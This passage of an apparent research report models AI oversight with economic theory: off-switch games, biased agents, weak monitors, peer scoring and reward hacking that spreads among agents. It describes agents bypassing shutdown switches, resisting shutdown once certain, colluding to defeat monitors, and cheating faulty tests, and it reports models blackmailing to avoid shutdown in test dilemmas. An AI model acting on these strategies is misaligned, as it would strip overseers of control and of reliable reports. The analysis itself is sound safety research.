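Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting over its next best option is

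σ²S − |μ|C.

Here S is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because she responds to the action's merits, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

This gain grows sharply with uncertainty. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 8, as in the numerical example, waiting for a faultless developer gains the agent 1.05, but with a standard deviation of 4 it gains only 0.12. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

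Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the agent as unsure as possible makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Deference isn't always desirable either. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

### How much bias deference can survive

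The agent in the off-switch game has no bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the main difference from economists' principal-agent models, and attribute any misalignment to the difficulty of writing down the right reward. But we can still calculate the effect of a bias from the game's payoffs.

Suppose the agent gains an extra β whenever the removal happens, whether or not the developer approved it. With a faultless developer, acting is now worth 6 + β to the agent. Waiting is worth 8 + 0.8β, because she allows only 80 percent of removals. The agent defers as long as

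8 + 0.8β > 6 + β,

which means β < 10. In general, waiting beats acting by

Pr(U < 0) × (E[−U | U < 0] − β).

The agent therefore defers only when β is below the average harm of the actions the human would stop. The probability of a harmful action does not affect this threshold, because the agent loses its private gain exactly when the human prevents harm.

Human error lowers the threshold quickly.

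| Developer's error rate ε | Value of waiting to an unbiased agent | Largest β at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 0.15 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 |

An error rate of 10 percent, which an unbiased agent would tolerate easily, cuts the tolerable bias by more than half.

The same calculation works in the running example if the developer, rather than the agent, knows the state. Suppose a fix of size 0.25 is in place and the agent could replace it with one of size 0.75. With squared losses, the larger fix is worth θ − 0.5 to the developer and θ − 0.5 + b to the agent, so β equals b. The developer would stop the replacement whenever θ is below 0.5, and the average harm in those cases is 0.25. The agent therefore defers if its bias is below 0.25.

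If the agent also knows θ, it decides case by case. With a bias of β = 0.1, it bypasses her only when θ is between 0.4 and 0.5, where the larger fix harms her by less than 0.1. A biased agent that knows exactly how much harm an action would do never evades the switch when that harm would exceed β. An agent that doesn't know must rely on the average harm, so once β exceeds that average, it bypasses her every time, including in the worst cases.

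The developer can raise the threshold by penalizing evasion, for instance through audits after the fact. At β = 15, acting is worth 21 to the agent and waiting is worth 20, so an expected penalty above 1 for disabling the switch would make it wait.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything that matters to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do best to bypass the human even when it has exactly her goal and she is perfectly rational.

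In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code for the job and only it knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
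| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four combinations is 1.

The user and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and asks her only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then 7/4. The user makes the same choices as before when asked, but she no longer stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked. A developer who saw this agent run code without asking might suspect that it was biased, although it isn't.

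Garber and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows. The agent can always defer if the human is that side, and never needs to defer if the agent is. The problem also disappears if one side can tell the other everything it has observed.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always waits if the user knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the agent runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, which here involves fewer checks. Letting the agent send slightly more detailed messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the agent always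 waits, but almost never does once it has one more possible message.

More information never lowers the payoff if both sides play optimally, but it can if the human ignores what the agent reveals by deciding to ask. A developer who wants a high rate of deference may therefore choose a different design from one who wants good results. Garber and colleagues see a reason to value deference for its own sake, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people want. They don't know how often real situations resemble their examples.

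### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a long series. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action, and a control layer chooses whether to "play", which carries the action out, or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately assume that she can't intervene when the agent plays, so that they can study when an agent would choose to defer without being forced.

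Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent's freedom is safe. If switching from asking to playing in some situation benefits the agent, it doesn't harm the human, provided that two conditions hold:

- The game is a *potential game*. This means that a single shared function tracks both parties' incentives, so that when either one changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the function does.
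- The part of the human's payoff that the shared function leaves out doesn't fall when the agent asks less often.

If the agent gains by switching to play, the shared function rises by the same amount. The human's payoff changes by that amount plus the change in the part of the payoff that the function leaves out. Neither is negative, so the human is no worse off.

These conditions rule out the kind of bias this report is about. In the feature-removal example, if the developer oversees, an agent with β = 15 gains 1 by playing instead of asking, while the developer loses 2. No single function can track both parties' incentives in this case or for any other β above zero. The simplest way to satisfy the conditions is to give both parties the same reward, but the theorem is then trivial. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, not as facts about existing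 agents.

They also prove a version for small conflicts. If each party's reward at every step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, the human loses at most

4κ/(1 − γ)

when the agent switches to play for its own benefit. Here γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so even a small bias at each step could allow a large total loss.

In the first of their two experiments, a simulated agent had learned an efficient route across a grid. The experimenters then put lava in three places along it. The "human", also a simple program, could recognize lava but didn't know the way, so it corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Both learned from a shared reward, with a large penalty for entering lava and small ones for asking and overseeing. The rate of violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and both sides ended up intervening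 about 28 percent of the time.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's instructions leave out something important. One copy of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent, and another played the human. In scenarios held back from training, the trained agent asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The copy playing the human stepped in at nearly the same rates, so the two had learned to coordinate without a separate message channel. But they had the same reward, and the scenarios guaranteed that asking and overseeing together would avoid the danger. The experiment didn't test a biased agent or a real human supervisor.

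### When asking has to serve as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides to this set-up. Only the human knows what she values, and only the agent knows how good its proposed action is.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator can't see. For this operator, the grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, so the grasp seems to be worth

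0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

If the human treats a request for oversight as routine, she will let the robot continue. Asking also lowers the payoff by 100 because it takes time. A robot that expects her to approve therefore gains nothing by asking and goes ahead with the dangerous grasp, even though both would have preferred to stop.

The robot and the operator can avoid the harm if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know how much she cares about accidents, but asking is worthwhile if there is at least a 12 percent chance that she would want to stop. In the example that chance is 50 percent, and they gain an average of 96 per grasp by following the shared rule.

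Under this rule, whether the robot should ask doesn't depend on how common hazards are. That matters only if the operator ignores the warning in the request, because she then oversees only if she already thinks a hazard is more than about 34 percent likely. If an agent asked about everything, she would again have to rely on her earlier estimate, because its requests would no longer distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

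Tong's robot has no bias, but the same payoffs show how one would affect its requests. If it gained β from every completed grasp, it would still ask about this hazard as long as β was below 640. It would not ask about milder hazards, and it would never ask about a safe grasp, since asking could only get the grasp stopped. If an agent is biased towards acting, the operator can therefore infer from a request that there is a hazard, but can't infer from the lack of one that the action is safe.

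Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the hazard in two ways. She may see the results, since 90 percent of hazardous grasps drop something, but then she learns from the accidents that oversight should have prevented. Or the robot can keep asking even though she ignores its first request, so that she recognizes the warning by the next round. Tong shows that continuing to ask can be better than never asking, but leaves open which long-run policy is best.

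### If the agent becomes certain

The main objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty is that the uncertainty may not last. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent that is unsure of its goal would do better to avoid shutdown, learn what it can about the goal by observing people, and then pursue the goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no more reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown even while it is still unsure.

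The off-switch game does not let the agent disable the switch and then gather information itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. In the feature-removal example, suppose the developer errs 10 percent of the time, which gives the agent an expected payoff of 7 from waiting. If the agent could disable the switch and find out for itself whether she needs the feature, and doing so reduced its payoff by 0.5, it would expect 7.5. It would then bypass her instead of waiting, even though it started out just as uncertain.

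A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent believe it can't learn the goal from observation. Arbital points out that this belief would undermine the agent's reason for deferring. The agent defers because it thinks people's choices reflect the true goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by observing them.

One reply is that the developer also benefits from being bypassed in this example. Her average payoff rises from 7 to 7.5 because the agent has correctly learned what she wants and avoids her mistakes. On this view, an agent that has learned the right goal doesn't need an off switch, and if an agent has learned the wrong goal, the problem is how it learns.

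But people want an off switch mainly in case the agent has learned the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It could ask people about colours forever without learning that they don't want the paperclips. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* similarly proves that a robot whose model of human preferences omits something people care about can go on making mistakes indefinitely. The first reply therefore works only if the agent can learn the right goal, and the designer can't be sure that it can.

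Another reply is that complete certainty may be a long way off. The agent that is 99 percent sure but could do 500 units of harm still defers to a fairly unreliable developer. Uncertainty about rare disasters might therefore keep agents correctable long enough for researchers to examine what the agents have learned. Agents also have less reason to resist a stop that cancels only one action, as in Tong's model, than one that ends all their future work. Uncertainty could thus serve as a temporary safeguard, but it doesn't help with an agent that is confidently wrong about which outcomes are disasters.

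Some researchers look for designs that don't depend on uncertainty. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that ranks safety goals strictly above the agent's task.

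A developer can also prevent the coding agent from bypassing her, for example by keeping the credentials for the live product in a separate system that requires her approval. The agent can then only wait for her decision or shut itself down. In the feature-removal example, it would wait as long as she erred less than 80 percent of the time, and a bias towards acting would only strengthen its incentive to submit its plan. Its uncertainty about the goal would no longer matter much, but the developer would depend on the agent being unable to get around the approval requirement.

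## Using one agent to oversee another

A human who must approve every plan slows the work down, and she often knows too little to judge the plans. She can instead use a second agent to check the first. The second agent may be biased too, so she needs to know when two biased agents serve her better than one.

### Consulting two advisers

Suppose the client asks two advisers for the right share, and neither hears the other's answer. Both want her to invest too much, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.3. She plans to follow the lower figure. If one adviser is honest, the other can't raise her investment by exaggerating, because she will ignore the higher figure. Both may therefore as well tell the truth, in which case she loses nothing.

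*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) explains why the client shouldn't count on this plan. The advisers can agree beforehand that each will add 0.1, and neither then has a reason to break the agreement. The plan also fails if advisers occasionally misjudge the right share. A client who hears 0.4 and 0.5 can no longer be sure that the lower figure is correct, so her best choice is between the two, and advisers can again gain by exaggerating.

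Now suppose one adviser wants the client to invest 0.2 more than is best for her, and the other wants her to invest 0.2 less. If the first says 0.6 and the second says 0.5, she knows that someone has lied but not who. To make lying unprofitable for both, she would have to invest 0.2 or less, or 0.9 or more, which is far from what either adviser suggested. If she can commit to this punishment, she will get honest answers. If she can't, she would carry it out only if she believed the right share was that extreme, which is far-fetched.

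In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan let the client consult the advisers one after the other. No equilibrium reveals everything the advisers know. Adding a second adviser never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. If the advisers can also rebut each other in a longer debate, the client may learn everything they know.

She can do much better when the decision has two parts. Suppose she must choose how much to invest in stocks and how much to invest abroad. Adviser A wants her to invest 0.2 too much in stocks but is unbiased about foreign investments, while adviser B is biased about foreign investments but not about stocks. She can ask each about the part on which he is unbiased.

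Battaglini proves that a similar method works for almost any pair of biases. Suppose B instead wants 0.1 too much of both. The client asks A for the sum of the two figures and B for the stock figure alone. If B is honest, A's answer can change only the foreign figure, on which he is unbiased. If A is honest, B can raise one figure only by lowering the other equally. This gains him nothing because he wants both to be higher by the same amount. In general, the client asks each adviser about the quantity that the other would like to inflate.

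The published version, Battaglini (2002), stresses that this works however large the conflicts are. With squared losses it also withstands collusion, because the advisers would not stick to any other pair of answers that is better for them. But the client must know the direction of each bias, and the method fails if the two biases point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. For example, two advisers who both want only more stocks are no better than one. Battaglini also assumes that the state can take any value, so that every pair of answers describes a possible state.

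### Competition among AI providers

The advisers in these models can't commit to being honest, but AI companies can commit to some extent, because releasing a model fixes how it will answer. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who knows how several companies' models behave, talks to all of them and then makes her own decision.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults models built by competing drug companies. Suppose 40 percent of patients do better on drug A and 60 percent on drug B. Choosing the right drug is worth 1 per patient to the doctor and to each company, and each company gains another 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug.

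If only company A offers a model, its most profitable model recommends drug A for everyone who needs it and for two thirds of the other patients. Half of those recommendations are right, which is just enough for the doctor to follow them. She prescribes drug A to 80 percent of patients and is right 60 percent of the time, no better than if she always prescribed drug B. Company A earns an average of 2.2 per patient, compared with 1.8 from an honest model.

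Company B earns only 1.0 in this situation. If it releases an honest model, the doctor learns the right drug for every patient, so company A's model can no longer mislead her, and company B's average rises to 2.2.

Collina and colleagues prove that competition works this way in every equilibrium if some weighted average of the companies' interests matches the user's. In the example, the plain average does, because one company or the other always collects the bonus. The proof is by contradiction and assumes that the user does worse in equilibrium than she would with an honest model. Any company could release an honest model, and she would then make the same decisions whichever company released it. In equilibrium no company gains by switching to an honest model, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. But that average matches the user's payoff, which would rise. If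 the average differs from her interests by at most ε, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model.

The condition fails when the companies share a bias. If some patients need no drug at all, both companies still gain from every prescription, and no weighting cancels their common interest in prescribing too much. In the running example, the condition requires biases on both sides of zero. (There, though, an adviser who could commit would choose honesty even without a competitor, because his expected loss is always the client's plus b².)

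The theorem also assumes that the user understands each model well enough to interpret its answers, and that she could learn the best decision from a perfectly aligned model. Collina and colleagues drop the second assumption in a version where she tests all the models and then uses only the best one.

They also tested whether averages of imperfect models match people's interests better than single models do. They wrote a prompt for judging ethical scenarios, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgments on 1,000 scenarios. The best weighted combination matched the original prompt's judgments substantially better than any single version did. The same was true when they combined language models' survey answers to approximate those of real people. But rephrasing one prompt tends to produce errors in different directions, which averaging can cancel. The errors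 of competing companies' models may not cancel if the companies train on similar data.

### A weak monitor and a strong agent

Bergemann and colleagues study a human who uses a weak monitor to oversee a strong agent, an arrangement that AI researchers call *scalable oversight*. The strong agent knows the state θ and has a bias of b. The monitor doesn't know the state and can't do the task itself, but it can see b, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning. The monitor has its own bias w, so it wants the action θ + w. The human can give the monitor one of three powers:

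- to approve the agent, which gives it full discretion, or reject it, which fixes the action at 0.5;
- to choose the agent's permitted set;
- to choose the agent's reward for each action.

Suppose w is 0.1, and the agent's bias is 0.3 with probability p and zero otherwise.

A monitor that can only approve or reject will always approve, because even the biased agent acts only 0.2 above the monitor's ideal, and the monitor prefers that to a fixed action of 0.5. The human therefore loses 0.09 whenever the agent is biased, or 0.09p on average.

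If the monitor chooses which actions to permit, it caps the biased agent's actions at 0.9. The human would have set the cap at 0.7, but the monitor prefers higher actions than she does. For the same reason, it forbids the unbiased agent from taking any action below 0.2. The human loses 0.0633 if the agent is biased and 0.0027 if it isn't, for an average loss of 0.0027 + 0.0607p, where p is the probability that the agent is biased.

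A monitor that chooses the reward subtracts 0.4 per unit of action from the biased agent's reward and adds 0.2 per unit to the unbiased agent's. Both agents then choose θ + 0.1, the action the monitor wants, and the human's loss is 0.01 whatever p is.

| Probability p that the agent is biased | Approve or reject | Choose permitted set | Choose reward | Human's own cap, no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
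| 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 0.1 | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.0066 |
| 0.2 | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.01 | 0.0128 |
| 0.5 | 0.0450 | 0.0330 | 0.01 | 0.0296 |

Among the three powers, approving or rejecting is best for the human when p is below about 0.09. Choosing the permitted set is best between 0.09 and 0.12, and choosing the reward is best above 0.12.

More power always helps the monitor, but it can hurt the human. A more powerful monitor makes better use of what it knows about the agent, but it does so to get the action it prefers. When the agent is probably unbiased, there is little to correct, so the monitor mostly adds its own bias.

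The last column shows the human's loss if she sets the best common cap herself, without the monitor. In this example, she loses less that way than with a monitor that approves or that chooses the permitted set, whatever p is. The monitor is worth using only if it chooses the reward and p is above about 0.15. A less biased monitor would be worth using at a lower p. With w = 0.05 and p = 0.05, her loss is 0.0025 if the monitor chooses the reward and 0.0034 under her own cap.

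### Limiting the monitor's choice of rewards

The human can use the monitor's knowledge without its bias affecting the outcome if she restricts the rewards it may choose. In the example, she only needs to let it choose between no charge and a charge of 0.6 per unit, which exactly cancels a bias of 0.3. If the agent is biased, its actions will be 0.1 below the monitor's ideal with the charge and 0.2 above it without, so the monitor imposes the charge. If the agent is unbiased, the charge would push its actions 0.4 below the monitor's ideal, so the monitor chooses no charge. The agent picks θ in both cases, so the human loses nothing.

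This is not enough if the agent's bias could be anything between 0 and 0.3. The menu then needs a charge for every possible bias, and a monitor that sees a bias of 0.3 will choose the charge meant for 0.2. Bergemann and colleagues deter this with bait: besides any action between 0 and 1, the agent may take one of two extreme actions, such as −0.6 and 1.6. They set the reward for 1.6 so that the agent takes it only if it would still like to go above 1 after the charge, which never happens when the charge is correct.

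If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the agent chooses θ + 0.1 in most states, as the monitor wants. But whenever θ is above 0.9, the agent chooses 1.6 instead. This raises the monitor's loss from 0.01 to about 0.03, so the monitor prefers to choose the correct charge. Similarly, the bait at −0.6 deters the monitor from overstating the bias.

The human only needs to know a limit on the size of the monitor's bias, not the bias itself. If she knows that the bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, the upper bait must be above about 1.56. A larger possible bias requires more extreme bait.

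Bergemann and colleagues assume that the monitor sees the agent's bias exactly. With bait at −0.6 and 1.6, if the monitor misjudges the bias by only 0.02, the agent takes an extreme action in 2 percent of states. The human then loses almost 0.008, nearly as much as if she had let the monitor choose any reward it liked.

Collusion would also defeat the bait, which works only because the agent exploits the monitor's false report. If both want higher actions than the human does, they could agree that the monitor will understate the bias and the agent will not take the bait. Both would gain, although the agent would be tempted to break the agreement in the highest states.

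Developers have begun to use one model to help set another's rewards. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which one model criticized another's work before an AI judge assigned the training reward. This reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

### Scoring agents against each other

A human can also use what agents know about each other. Suppose two coding agents inspect a software release that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Exactly one of them sees a warning sign if the release is unsafe, and neither does if it is safe. Both agents want to ship the release either way, but the human wants to ship it only if it is safe.

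An agent that has seen no warning thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has seen none either. An agent that has seen a warning is certain that the other hasn't. Bergemann and colleagues use this difference to reward honesty. Each agent's score depends on its own report and the other's:

| Own report | Other reports no warning | Other reports a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 7/9 | 1/9 |
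| Warning | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is honest. An agent that has seen no warning expects a score of 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents one. An agent that has seen a warning expects 1 if it reports the warning and 7/9 if it conceals it. Honesty raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The human adds a charge that cancels each agent's private gain from shipping and a prohibitive penalty for shipping when either agent has reported a warning. Both agents are then honest, and she ships only safe releases.

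Bergemann and colleagues prove that peer scoring can implement any rule the agents can carry out, provided that different types of agent hold different beliefs about the others. The human must know what each type believes and wants, and must be able to make the scores large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by lying. The closer two types' beliefs are, the larger the scores must be. If the two probabilities in the example differed by 0.01 instead of a third, the scores would have to be about 1,100 times as large to give honesty the same advantage. Scores that large are possible, at least in theory, because the rewards are free.

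If both agents agree to report no warning every time, each earns 7/9 instead of an average of 2/3, and the human ships every unsafe release. Either agent could earn even more by breaking the agreement and reporting a warning, so the scheme has some protection against collusion. That protection is weaker if the agents can enforce the agreement.

A shared bias removes even this protection. Suppose the human uses two copies of one model, and either both are unbiased or both have a bias of 0.3. Each copy can infer the other's bias from its own, so biased and unbiased copies hold opposite beliefs about the other copy, and the theorem's condition holds. But two biased copies that both claim to be unbiased get the same top score as an honest pair, because their reports agree. If only one admitted its bias, it would be punished for disagreeing. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but so is the shared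 lie, which the biased copies prefer if it earns them more discretion.

Peer scoring has some experimental support. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can recover most of the accuracy that language models lose when researchers train them to deceive. Qiu's method doesn't require the designer to know the models' beliefs, because a separate expert model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, given another's.

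### Linking two agents' rewards

Bergemann and colleagues also consider two agents that each take an action after seeing the state. The human wants both actions to equal θ. She doesn't know either agent's bias, but she knows how one depends on the other.

The simplest case is when the biases are equal and opposite, such as 0.2 and −0.2. The human then only has to penalize disagreement. If each agent is penalized 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, the first chooses θ + 0.02 and the second θ − 0.02. Each error is a tenth of the agent's bias, whatever the size of the biases. A penalty of 49.5 times the squared difference would reduce the errors to a hundredth of the bias. As the penalty grows, both actions approach the state θ because it is midway between the actions the two agents prefer.

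If the two agents' biases are related in some other known way, the agents need different rewards. One bias must fall as the other rises, along a known curve, and both must be zero at the same point. The principal can then infer both biases from the difference between the two actions, and the rewards can correct them.

The disagreement penalty does not correct a shared bias. Two agents that each have a bias of 0.2 both choose θ + 0.2, so they incur no penalty. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.1, the agents choose θ + 0.12 and θ + 0.08, so the penalty removes most of their disagreement but leaves their average bias of 0.1. Collusion does no harm if the agents have equal and opposite biases and split the gains evenly, because they would move even closer to θ to reduce their penalties.

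### Chains of delegation

In many AI systems, a supervisor agent divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The supervisor is an agent to the human and a principal to the agents below it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that a principal-agent problem can arise in both relationships, because agents may have conflicting goals and each knows things that the one above it doesn't.

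A sub-agent sees files and tool results that it doesn't automatically pass on. A human supervisor rarely has time to read them all, since checking a task can take longer than doing it. An AI supervisor has more time, but it can process only a limited amount of text at once, and language models tend to miss details in long texts. Rauba and colleagues add that if monitoring everything took little effort, there would be little reason to delegate.

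They also describe two kinds of AI misconduct in economic terms. An agent that secretly works against its principal now is a case of hidden action, which better monitoring can address. An agent that behaves well until it has gained trust or authority is a case of hidden type, which calls for better screening before deployment.

In the weak-monitor model, a supervisor that can see its sub-agent's bias and freely set the sub-agent's rewards gets its own preferred action, θ + w, whatever the sub-agent's bias. If every supervisor in a chain had this much control, adding layers would not add bias, and the human's loss would depend only on the supervisor she dealt with directly. With less control, the sub-agents' biases also affect the action, which is why the human loses 0.063 instead of 0.01 when a monitor with a bias of 0.1 can only limit the actions of an agent with a bias of 0.3.

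Rauba and colleagues suggest reputation scores, tournaments and audits triggered by unusual behaviour as remedies, but leave their design to future work. They defend treating language models as maximizers on the grounds that developers train them to optimize an objective, but a trained model's objective may differ from the one its training rewarded.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Each agent in these models has a fixed bias, but a real agent's behaviour can depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

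Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

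When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. The cause seems to have been a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it.

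Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the workers. A model can evidently recognize misconduct that it would commit itself, which is encouraging for using one copy to check another. But of the 172 workers who then saw these cheats in the record, 59 cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected.

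Agents probably copied cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and the agents often said so in their written reasoning. The agents also got working code from the cheat for a test that no correct solution could pass, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread. The effect of the labels suggests that permission matters, but permission can't be the whole explanation.

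Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When the second problem had an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39 percent against 32.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. However, when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

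Warnings from honest agents helped most before anyone had accepted the cheat. In the networks, they limited cheating to 12 percent instead of 30. In a team experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the record had no labels, compared with 82 percent when it showed the cheat as accepted.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often a cascade of copied cheats would start in practice.

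Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but no one has tested this yet.

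## Whether AI systems meet the assumptions

Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone but nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. No single number could describe such an agent's bias, yet most of the models treat the bias as fixed. They also assume that the bias is not too large and that the agent pursues its aims efficiently. They assume that the principal can keep her promises, knows what she wants and can list what the agent might do. An overseer of an AI system should check all these assumptions, because different remedies depend on different ones.

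### Whether the bias is stable

A developer needs an estimate of the agent's bias to choose a cap, set a charge or correct the agent's reports, and that estimate usually comes from tests. If the bias is 0.02 on the test tasks but 0.3 on real ones, she will set the cap at 0.98 and expect a loss of about 0.0004, but her actual loss will be 0.07. If she instead subtracts 0.02 from the agent's reports, her loss will be 0.078. A budget for many decisions doesn't require this estimate, but it also fails if the bias varies from one decision to the next.

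Training can produce this gap between tests and real use. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and more such data lowered it to about 1 percent.

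A dataset in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice worked equally well, though it was less than a twentieth of the size of the largest dataset. Training on advice also improved results in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the dilemmas themselves did not. Two models can therefore get the same low score on a test even though only one of them behaves better elsewhere. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

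In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then reverted to behaving like the AI systems in the fiction it was trained on. In support of this, training on documents about Anthropic's intentions for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

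Other evidence is also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations and on larger models. But in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can end up with different values after identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer therefore can't infer the bias from the last stage of training alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for a team at Anthropic, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow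 contexts.

These findings are compatible because each concerns particular methods and tests. They mean that a developer should estimate the bias on tasks that differ from the training data, and should keep a cap in place in case the estimate is wrong. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a weak monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning to learn its bias may learn less than it used to.

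### Agents that treat rich and poor users differently

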